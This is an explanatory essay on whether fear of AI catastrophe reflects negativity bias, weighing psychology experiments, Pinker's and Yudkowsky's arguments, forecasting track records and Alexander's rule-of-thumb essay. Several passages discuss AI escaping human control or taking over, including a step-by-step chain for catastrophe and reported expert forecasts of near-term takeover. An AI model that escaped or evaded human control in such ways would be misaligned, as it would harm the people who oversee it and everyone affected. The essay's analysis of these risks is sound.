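# Replies to the claim that fear of AI catastrophe is a product of bias

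## The charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a bias

Some of the people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) warn of AI catastrophe, an outcome in which advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. Many of their critics dispute the forecast, while others attribute the fear to the way human minds handle bad news. One example is *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post published in June 2023 by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Its author thought a long essay against AI fears by the investor Marc Andreessen had left out negativity bias, which "connects all the different facets of AI doomism". The author traced this bias to the African savannah, where anxious people probably outlived relaxed ones and passed on their wariness. The author also called AI a "mixed bag", expected it to disrupt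 many jobs, and thought Andreessen could be accused of looking only at the upside.

A few terms recur in the dispute. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually gives a good enough answer quickly. A bias is a systematic error in judgement in a predictable direction, so someone who guesses too high as often as too low is inaccurate but not biased. Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad news or bad outcomes more weight than equally large good ones. A bias argument is a claim that a belief deserves less credit because a bias produced it. A direct argument is about the disputed facts, not the people who dispute them.

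*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who feared for human survival mainly described a loss of control. Twelve speakers described a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, whose goals would leave no place for humans. Others expected the technology to advance faster than human oversight. Optimistic guests mainly answered with direct arguments, saying that no credible near-term path leads to superintelligence or that a machine designed by people will lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. About two-thirds of the root disagreements between the two sides concerned forecasts or causes. However, podcast guests have hours to lay out their reasoning, and bias arguments are easier to find in short commentary.

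### The evidence for the charge

The charge is most persuasive when critics apply it to a danger that nobody can measure. There is no record of past AI catastrophes, so anyone who gives a probability is relying on judgement, which is open to bias. If people believe warnings a little too readily, and gloomy stories draw more readers, then alarming claims will spread further than reassuring ones. The people most inclined to see danger may also be the most inclined to study it and speak about it. Each of these biases could be small and their total still large, because they all raise the estimate and there are no statistics to correct it.

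Psychologists have tested parts of this. Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026), in *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, call it well established that people generally notice bad things sooner, remember them better and give them more weight when judging others. Researchers dispute the cause. Some think people evolved to attend to bad things because those things threatened survival, which is roughly the savannah story. Others think people attend to whatever stands out, and that bad things stand out because they are rarer and more varied than good ones. Good things sometimes have the advantage. For instance, people classify positive stimuli faster.

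The charge that fear of AI catastrophe is a bias depends on people believing bad news more readily, not just noticing it more. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) tested whether they do in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*. They worded each of ten facts in two ways, one stressing a hazard and the other a benefit, much as one can report either the share of people who are harmed in some activity or the share who come through it safely. They told 202 American volunteers that the statements came from news media and showed each volunteer only one version of each fact. On a scale from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (totally true), the hazard versions averaged 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. A repeat with 977 people gave averages of 4.59 and 4.16.

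Both versions rest on the same fact, so knowledge of the subject cannot explain the gap. The gap is small, though, at less than half a point, and it does not show whether people believe claims about hazards too readily or claims about benefits too slowly. In the repeat, people who saw the world as dangerous showed a slightly larger gap. This link was weak, but it gives some support to the idea that worriers are credulous.

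Fessler and colleagues also expected this bias to matter most where people have little chance to check a belief against the facts. They had students code 220 urban legends from the internet, and the students found hazards about three times as often as benefits. A critic could fairly say that claims about AI catastrophe are also hard to check.

Yet the same researchers do not see this tendency as simply a defect. They compare it to a smoke detector, which is designed to allow some false alarms because missing a fire is far worse than going off over burnt toast. Accepting false alarms makes sense only where real hazards are common enough, so the savannah argument is right that a habit that saved lives there may mislead people in a safer world. But whether it misleads people about AI depends on how dangerous AI is, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

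The evidence on media comes from Upworthy, a website that tested rival headlines for the same story by showing them to readers at random. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed its trials from 2013 to 2015. The full set held 22,743 trials and about 105,000 headline variations; after filtering, the main analysis used 12,448 trials. In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so one more negative word would bring roughly three extra clicks for every ten thousand times the headline appeared. That can matter a good deal to a publisher, though very little to any one reader. Words associated with fear lowered the click rate, contrary to the researchers' prediction,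 while words associated with sadness raised it, which complicates applying the study to AI.

Gloomy news does not automatically distort decisions either. Garcia Campos and Lempert (2025), in *Negative news exposure does not affect risk or ambiguity aversion*, showed some people a news video about a car crash and others one about train schedules, then offered everyone a series of choices between a sure $5 and a gamble. The crash video worsened people's mood, but in samples of 74 and 229 people it made no detectable difference to how often they gambled, whether they knew the odds or saw only part of them. Watching a two-minute video is very different from reading years of alarming headlines, so the study does not rule out a slower effect, but a critic who claims that such an effect exists needs separate evidence for it.

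### Pinker, a reply, and a popular version

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker made a fuller case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and in an essay adapted from it. He wrote that some supposed threats to humanity are "figments of cultural and historical pessimism", while others are real problems that people can work to solve. He put annihilation by AI in the first group and compared it to the fear that the Y2K bug would make computers fail when the year 2000 arrived.

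Pinker argued that a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 for an unprecedented event only reflects how confident the assessor feels that it will happen, because nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters. He thought that feeling tends to be inflated by negativity bias and by the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Commentators also have an incentive to foretell disaster, because it makes them look serious, while those who stay measured look complacent. Pinker also thought false alarms were dangerous. He noted that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s.

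He conceded that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real", and he also argued against the risks directly. He argued that intelligence need not bring a wish to dominate, because the two come together in humans for evolutionary reasons that do not apply to a machine. He added that people gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI would hardly be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. The talk of bias adds little if these arguments succeed, and it is hard to see how it could replace them if they fail.

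Torres, in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, objected to the word "pessimists". Many of the scholars most worried about extinction are enthusiastic about technology and hope for an end to disease, indefinitely long lives and the settlement of the galaxy. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the study of extinction risks, wrote a "Letter from Utopia" about how blissful future lives could be. Torres wrote that one can have such hopes and still shout that "there's a lion running toward us", and people who expect a great deal from the future also have more to lose if it never comes.

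This is a good answer to anyone who puts the warnings down to a gloomy temperament or culture. It works less well against negativity bias, because a cheerful person can still give a vivid danger too much weight, and the volunteers in the experiments were ordinary members of the public. Torres also objected to the evidence for that version of the charge. Pinker's footnote for the claim that biases inflate risk estimates cites a few pages of his earlier book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, but Torres found no mention of either bias there. Torres added that scholars of extinction risk know these biases well and write about them. That doesn't make them immune, but it was up to Pinker to show that their estimates were too high, and he didn't do so in the pages he cited.

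The charge has since reached a wider public. Sahil Bloom's *AI Negativity Bias*, a newsletter essay from early 2026, described a "Negativity Doom Loop" in which negative stories win clicks, writers notice, and they write more negative stories. His evidence was the 2.3% figure from Upworthy. That figure supports the claim that negative stories win clicks, but it does not establish that writers respond by writing more of them, and Upworthy's own headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Bloom was also writing about lost jobs and a damaged economy, so applying his conclusion to extinction goes beyond what he argued.

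The economist Michael Strain addresses the fear of extinction specifically in *What the AI Pessimists Are Missing*, a Project Syndicate commentary that Advisor Perspectives reprinted in May 2024. He cited a poll in which around four in ten Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could end the human race, and treated such fears as an example of the human tendency to dwell on what could be lost.

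### Error, motive and label

The charge so far has been that people who warn of AI catastrophe are sincere but mistaken, because of a flaw in human judgement. Critics often mix this charge with two others that need different evidence.

One version of the charge concerns motive. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the AI company Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning one that bends regulation to the company's advantage. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction can also serve as an advertisement for the technology's power. From the political left, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) makes a similar case but adds status as a motive alongside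 money, arguing that insiders who say their products could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important.

The charge that people have a motive to spread fear can easily be made in reverse against those who dismiss it. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch, and he had earlier dismissed talk of the end of humanity as "complete nonsense". But Huang sells more chips if AI grows with few restrictions, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. In the same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could soon destroy humanity. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." A sales motive is a poor explanation for a warning from someone who has just left the company, though he could still have wanted attention.

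The charge that people spread fear of AI catastrophe for profit is also hard to combine with the charge that negativity bias misleads them, because a person misled by bias sincerely believes the danger is real, while someone seeking profit need not believe it. A critic can make each charge against different people, but should then say which people.

The remaining charge is that people who fear AI catastrophe belong to a group, usually labelled "doomers". AEI's *Do We Need a Reboot?* (2023) says that "AI doomers often fall prey to a negativity bias" and that they overlook what society would lose by pausing AI research. Landymore's *Doom and Gloom* quotes Huang on a "doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". The word is now ordinary enough that Koçak and colleagues use it in a research paper. By itself, the label is evidence only of which side a person is on.

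In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of claims about AI, told readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. But he also objected to people who had called Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence and had spread falsehoods about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Marcus thought Coxon was well placed to report what colleagues at the AI companies believed, but less well placed to speak about some of the other issues.

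### The steps of the bias argument

Written out, the argument from error runs as follows.

1. A person believes that AI catastrophe is a serious danger and raises the alarm.
2. People tend to give bad news and bad outcomes too much weight.
3. That tendency produced this person's belief, or made it much stronger than the evidence warrants.
4. If someone would probably raise the alarm whether or not the danger were real, the alarm is weak evidence of danger.
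5. Modest conclusion: give this person's alarm less weight.
6. Strong conclusion: the danger is not real.

The motive and group versions follow the same steps, with money, status or loyalty in place of the bias. The experiments support step 2, within the limits already described, and step 4 is sound. Step 3 is the weak point, because none of the experiments tested people who warn about AI, and a general tendency in the public does not show why a particular researcher who has spent years on the question fears catastrophe.

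Proof that an expert is biased can cancel the effect of the expert's warning, but it cannot make the danger less likely than it seemed before the warning. Suppose a listener starts with a 10% belief that the danger is real, and an expert would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it were real and 30% of the time if it were not. On hearing the alarm, the listener should move to 25%. If bias doubles the expert's rate of false alarms to 60%, the listener should move only to about 14%. If the expert would raise the alarm in every case, the listener should stay at 10%. To conclude that the danger is not real, a critic needs a direct argument.

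People who take the danger seriously give three replies. The first is that known biases lead people to underestimate catastrophe. One such bias is scope neglect, the failure of concern to grow in proportion to the size of a harm. The second is that "it won't happen" is a rule of thumb based on past prophecies that failed, and that it adds no new evidence about AI. The third is that explaining why someone holds a belief does not show that the belief is false. The writer C. S. Lewis made this point when he gave the name "Bulverism" to the habit of assuming an opponent is wrong and then explaining how they came to be wrong.

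## The reply that bias makes people underestimate catastrophe

The first reply to the critics is that people have biases towards complacency as well as the negativity bias that makes them fearful, and that the biases towards complacency lead them to underestimate catastrophe. Its main source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a book chapter that he drafted in 2006 and published in 2008. Yudkowsky is one of the earliest and gloomiest writers on the dangers of AI, but the chapter covers global risks in general, from asteroids to engineered viruses. It relies on experiments about everyday judgement because, he wrote, no one had yet done experiments on how people think about extinction.

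### Biases that favour complacency

Many people who live on flood plains refuse flood insurance, even when subsidies keep its price far below the expected losses. One explanation, which Yudkowsky took from a 1962 study by Robert Kates, is that residents treat the floods they have experienced as the upper limit of what can happen. Dams and levees can make this worse by preventing the small, regular floods. People then feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare flood that gets through does enough damage to raise the yearly average.

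Pinker blamed the availability heuristic for inflated fears of AI. The same heuristic makes people who live on flood plains too calm, because they can't recall a larger flood than those they have experienced. It may also make people underestimate the risk of human extinction, which nobody has experienced. The nearest case may be the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive, but it happened long before writing existed.

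A record without disasters can mislead even people who study it. Yudkowsky described an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 on average, yet an investor has an even chance of winning 34 times in a row and concluding that it is safe.

Hindsight also makes past disasters look more predictable than they were. In an experiment based on a real court case, two groups judged whether a city should have guarded against a flood at a drawbridge. The first group knew only what the city had known beforehand, and 76% of them thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. The second group also learned that the flood had happened, and 57% of them thought it so foreseeable that the city had been negligent. People who think past disasters were easy to foresee will expect to foresee the next one.

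Scope neglect is the best-known bias in the chapter. Researchers told three groups that birds were drowning in uncovered oil ponds and asked how much extra tax they would accept to pay for protective nets. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and base their answer on how that picture makes them feel, so the number of birds hardly matters. Another study found a similar effect with human lives, where a 600-fold increase in deaths attributed to chlorinated drinking water raised what people would pay to avoid it only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

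The last bias Yudkowsky discusses comes from social psychology. In an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room where volunteers sat. Of those who were alone, 75% left to report it. In groups of three, someone reported it only 38% of the time. Had each of the three acted as people do when alone, at least one would have reported it 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). Volunteers who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it 10% of the time. People in a group leave the job to each other and take one another's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky thought this might partly answer people who ask why, if a danger to humanity is real, more people aren't doing something about it.

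### Seven steps and seven dangers

Yudkowsky also drew on the finding that people overestimate the chance that several likely things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will. If a plan has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it feels fairly safe, but all seven steps succeed only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Similarly, if there are seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance, at least one occurs 52% of the time.

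This matters for reassurances that list many conditions. If humanity is safe only while A, B, C, D and E all hold, each condition is another way for things to go wrong, although the added detail may make the reassurance sound more convincing. Yudkowsky argued that this applies to extinction in the next century, because any one of several dangers could cause it, including some nobody has thought of.

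The 52% figure assumes that the seven dangers are independent. If they tend to strike together, the chance of at least one is lower, and it falls to 10% if they always coincide. Critics can also use this kind of arithmetic on AI alone. They can describe AI catastrophe as a chain in which someone has to build a superintelligence, its goals have to conflict with human survival, it has to escape control, and people have to fail to stop it. If each step has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is about 6%. People who expect catastrophe answer that there are many routes to losing control and that safety has to hold on all of them. Psychology can't settle which description is right, because that depends on how AI systems and the safeguards around them work.

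### Concern, belief and the biases that inflate fear

A reply to the charge of exaggeration has to show that people's probability estimates are too low, but several of these findings aren't about probability estimates. The bird study is the clearest example. The researchers told volunteers how many birds were dying, so the volunteers had nothing to estimate, and the result shows only how much they cared. A critic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in ten thousand can accept every experiment on scope neglect without changing that estimate. Scope neglect does support a different complaint, that people would do too little about a given risk of extinction even if they had its probability right.

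The smoke experiment is partly about belief, since people who see others looking calm conclude that there is no emergency. But the experiment could show that people underreacted because the smoke was real. Both calm and alarm about AI can spread by imitation, and people may also be calm because they have looked into it and found little to fear.

Overconfidence is more directly relevant. When people judged which of two causes of death was more common, the answers they backed at odds of a million to one or better were right only 90% of the time. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who calls AI catastrophe practically impossible without data or a well-tested model, and an equally good reason to distrust someone who is 99% sure it will happen.

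The chapter also reports biases that inflate fear. People greatly overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones. They judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and their errors closely matched how much space newspapers gave to each kind of death. So the availability heuristic makes people too calm about dangers they have never experienced, but it also makes them too frightened of rare dangers they often read about. AI catastrophe has never happened but is the subject of many stories, so the heuristic could bias people in either direction.

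Vivid detail has a similar effect. A group of business students who were about to travel to Bangkok said they would pay an average of $7.44 for terrorism insurance covering the whole trip. Another group would pay $17.19 for insurance covering only the flight home, although cover for the whole trip includes that flight. Each detail added to a story about how AI kills everyone can likewise make the story seem more probable while making it less probable. Yudkowsky also complained about reporters who mention the *Terminator* films in stories about AI as if the films were a precedent. He added that films may also falsely reassure people, because in most of them someone saves the world.

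Information about risks and benefits can also bias estimates of danger in either direction. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found that people rated a technology's risks lower after learning of its benefits, and its benefits lower after learning of its risks, though the information about one implied nothing about the other. Yudkowsky recalled that when he expected more good from AI than from any other technology, it gave him "not the least anxiety". An enthusiast may underestimate the danger of AI in this way, and someone who has read mostly about its dangers may overestimate it.

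Counting biases cannot settle whether people overestimate or underestimate the risk on balance. The experiments measure different things on different subjects, and they don't show how much each bias affects someone's thinking about AI. Yudkowsky did not claim to have worked out the net effect, and he closed the chapter by warning readers against accusing others of bias.

### How the bird study has fared

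Some of the evidence is also less settled than the chapter suggests. The bird study used contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Exxon funded the study after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, and the study's lead author has written that the team was preparing for litigation. An oil company facing claims for environmental damage would benefit from evidence that such surveys are unreliable. The result may still be right, but Exxon's interest in it is a reason to look at what other researchers found.

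Studies of whether people offer more money to address larger problems have had mixed results. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) analysed a survey that asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four different sizes in Arctic Norway. Its main analysis was ambiguous on whether size mattered. *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) found that people who watched high-quality video presentations about the Amazon rainforest offered more to conserve more of it, and that the videos worked as well as virtual reality. *Unit Asking*, a large replication by Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues, found that asking people what they would give to help one recipient before asking what they would give to help several raised donations for children, animals and the environment.

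So scope neglect seems to depend a good deal on how researchers put the question, but the original team has not dropped its case. William Desvousges, the lead author of the bird study, and two colleagues accused Whitehead of twelve mistakes in his criticism of a later study of theirs. Whitehead (2024) conceded one but maintained that correcting it left his conclusions unchanged, and he called most of the other eleven fairly standard practice.

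The bystander effect also varies with the situation. Yudkowsky noted that it shrinks or disappears when people believe the victim depends on them in particular. He was more confident about the tendency to find detailed stories more likely, which he said had held up in every experiment designed to explain it away.

### Which way forecasts of AI have erred

Forecasts about AI are better evidence than experiments with birds or smoke. Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but many forecasts of AI progress can now be checked. A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity had 169 participants, some of them subject experts and others "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in short-range prediction. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check of the results, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by then.

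Both groups had underestimated AI. On four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But the same people had expected too much of climate technology, so their errors about AI did not come from a general habit of expecting too little from new technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

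If fear distorts judgement, people who fear AI might be expected to exaggerate its progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allows a rough test. It scored 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. These were some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

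| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks solved | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

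They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", which it did. They overestimated how worried the public would become, but their errors did not consistently lean towards alarm. The forecasters were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter, so they may not represent everyone who worries about AI.

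Forecasts that came due in 2026 mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with predictions from several groups, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Progress in mathematics surprised nearly everyone. In December 2024, the median estimate among over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In 2025, the median expert in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one in September 2026. He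 also noted that most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by then.

People who expect AI to transform the world very soon have revised their dates in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* tracks the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. When it was published in April 2025, Kokotajlo put even odds on AI matching top experts at virtually all mental work by 2028, and Lifland by 2031. By January 2026 they had moved those dates to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, because progress had been slower than they expected and they had corrected their model.

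The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reversed direction and moved both dates about a year and a half earlier, even though events were running at only about 65% of the scenario's pace. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

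In 2021 Lifland did what the critics advise and discounted the views of people in AI safety, because he assumed they leaned towards early dates. His median date was then 2060. By July 2022 he had concluded that he had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of AI ability, and he moved his median to 2050. By April 2025 it was 2031. No one can yet say that 2060 was wrong, but the discount had not made him more accurate on the questions that had been settled.

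### Progress and danger

People who underestimated AI progress have not necessarily underestimated its danger. The chance of AI catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that very powerful AI exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it leads to catastrophe if it does. If someone puts the first number at 20% and the second at 5%, the total is 1%. If faster progress raises the first number to 80%, the total rises to 4%. But someone who puts the second number at 0.1% would move only from 0.02% to 0.08%. Forecasts of test scores provide very little evidence about the second number, which is the source of much of the disagreement. Rapid progress could raise it by leaving less time for safety work, or lower it if AI helps make other AI safe.

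The tournament's results support treating the two questions separately. The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their views of the risk to humanity. This doesn't show whether the worried or the unworried are right, but it leaves little basis for treating a good record of forecasting AI progress as evidence of good judgment about extinction.

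More recent surveys have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that over nine months its panels came to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. On a ten-point scale of a technology's importance, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Yet 57.5% of the experts expected the overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the expert estimate of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. It also reports forecasts from four leading AI models, with a median of 0.47% by 2030. The median was only 1.42 times as high when the forecasts were conditional on AI abilities reaching the upper end of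 each model's forecast for the next six months.

Some people have revised their view of the danger itself. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November Christiano thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. A change of mind by someone who has studied the problem for years deserves some weight, but a critic can still ask whether bias shaped the new judgement, because there are no results to check it against, as there were for the forecasts of AI progress.

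## The reply that a rule of thumb is not evidence

The second reply to the critics is that "it won't happen" is only a rule of thumb, however often it proves right. The usual source is "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", a February 2022 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. His examples of rules that are almost always true include two that bear on the dispute, that a new invention won't change everything and that a potential threat won't destroy the world. The essay itself is not about AI or negativity bias.

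### The guard and the volcano

Alexander imagined a security guard at a shop that almost nobody wants to rob. At first the guard checks every noise, and it is always the wind, so he stops checking. He is still right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. The shop needs a guard for the rare noise that isn't the wind, and he will miss it.

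In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her experts study the lava and occasionally warn her. Others secretly rely on a rock with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident experts, who are right almost every year. After 500 years only the confident experts are left, and they are still reassuring her when the volcano erupts and kills everyone.

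The chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰). So experts who never looked at the volcano would have a 61% chance of making no mistakes in that time, and no one could judge their skill from their record.

Alexander's main worry was that such experts make other people too confident. Suppose someone knows the rule and is 99.9% sure that there is no danger, or odds of 999 to 1. After several experts all say there is no danger, they become 99.999% sure, or 99,999 to 1. To justify that hundredfold rise in the odds, the experts' answers would have to be about 100 times more likely if there is no danger than if there is. But these experts would say "no danger" in either case, so their answers are not evidence, however many of them agree, and the listener should have stayed at 99.9%.

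Ten critics who dismiss AI catastrophe on the grounds that predictions of doom always fail provide no more evidence than one, since they are all repeating the same rule. Pinker's argument that a machine need not want to dominate anyone is different because it is about AI rather than predictions of doom in general. People who fear AI catastrophe can also overcount their support if they treat colleagues who got their opinions from each other as independent sources.

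### When a warning is worth acting on

Suppose the queen's honest experts warn of an eruption in 90% of the years when the volcano erupts and in 5% of the quiet years. In 100,000 years there would be about 100 eruptions, 90 of them with a warning, and 4,995 false alarms. Only 90 of the 5,085 warnings, or about 1.8%, would be right, but an eruption would still be about 18 times as likely in a year with a warning as in an average year.

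A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an evacuation costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million in damage if the volcano erupted. Evacuating after a warning prevents an average of $1.77 million in damage, which is more than it costs, so the queen should do it. Evacuating in a year chosen at random prevents an average of only $100,000, so she should not. If an eruption would do only $30 million in damage, she should not evacuate even after a warning, although the warnings are just as accurate as before.

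### Mowshowitz's objections

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to Alexander in *Rock is Strong* that he doubted many of these rules are right 99.9% of the time. One of Alexander's characters is a sceptic who insults every strange idea and has been wrong only once, about fluvoxamine, a proposed Covid treatment. Mowshowitz pointed out that one mistake at that rate implies a thousand columns, or about ten years at two a week. A rule against perpetual motion machines could do even better, but he didn't believe a rule against unconventional Covid treatments could. He also thought that a futurist who gives every big change almost no chance would do much worse than other forecasters as soon as one happened, and some forecasts of AI progress have since failed in this way.

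This objection is a problem for Alexander's examples, but it doesn't help people who want to dismiss AI catastrophe. If a rule is right 98% of the time instead of 99.9%, the remaining danger is twenty times as large.

Mowshowitz's objection that checking every case may not be worthwhile is more useful to the critics. Another of Alexander's characters, a doctor, tells every patient to take two aspirin. Mowshowitz estimated that she would see 160,000 patients in a forty-year career. If three died of something she missed, and one of them could not have been saved anyway, examining everyone properly would have saved two lives, or one for about every 80,000 patients. Those examinations would also have produced false positives and unnecessary treatment. Likewise, if a port's forecasters are little better than chance at predicting hurricanes, its ships should sail regardless of the forecast.

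Mowshowitz also thought incentives explained much of the experts' behaviour. An expert who suspects an eruption but expects to be punished for saying so will keep quiet, whether or not "no eruption" is a good rule. He suggested that the queen should reward warnings that were reasonable at the time, and become suspicious if too many years pass without a warning.

He also thought listeners could avoid being fooled, because anyone who knows the rule can guess that the experts are using it. But he allowed that experts provide some evidence when they repeat a less reliable rule, one that is right perhaps 90% of the time, because they confirm that the rule fits the case. This exception matters for AI because people disagree about whether the usual rules fit.

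Mowshowitz conceded that the calculation changes when the threat is to everyone, and gave unsafe artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) as an example. With 8 billion people now alive, a 0.1% chance of human extinction is equivalent, on average, to 8 million deaths. That would justify many precautions if they worked. But one can do the same calculation for any imagined threat to humanity, and the result is far smaller if the chance is one in a billion. The rule that the world doesn't end is no help in choosing between those probabilities.

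### The argument from failed prophecies

Critics usually support the rule with examples. Reason magazine recalled that S. Dillon Ripley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had forecast that 75% of animal species would die out before 2000. It also cited a petroleum geologist who predicted in 2002 that oil production would peak around 2022 and that the consequences might include human extinction. It concluded that people should take fears of AI "with a grain of salt".

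Ben Landau-Taylor gave a fuller version in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). In the 1930s the British politician Stanley Baldwin expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation, mainly through air attack. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, which was fought with pikes and muskets. Later generations feared worldwide radiation, mass starvation in the 1970s and the exhaustion of metals.

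Landau-Taylor saw a pattern in these scares. Thinkers describe something that could destroy civilisation in principle, and then some of them present a vivid case that it will happen soon. The careful ones say it is only a scenario, so nobody can prove them wrong, but activists and journalists drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest. Landau-Taylor accepted that technology has become more destructive since 1918, and he wanted people to judge each prediction on its technical merits. He did not conclude from the history that AI is safe, but he thought it was a reason to insist on an argument with no missing steps.

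Some versions are much weaker. In 2024 Alexander replied to a long social media thread about people who had once feared coffee, which implied that AI would turn out to be harmless because coffee had. He answered that people had worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. One groundless fear shows only that some fears are groundless, which everyone already knew. To draw a stronger conclusion from history, a critic would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander thought nobody had. In 2019 he had made a similar point about rival biases.

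He also admitted that people on his own side argue this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. Strictly speaking, the story shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible.

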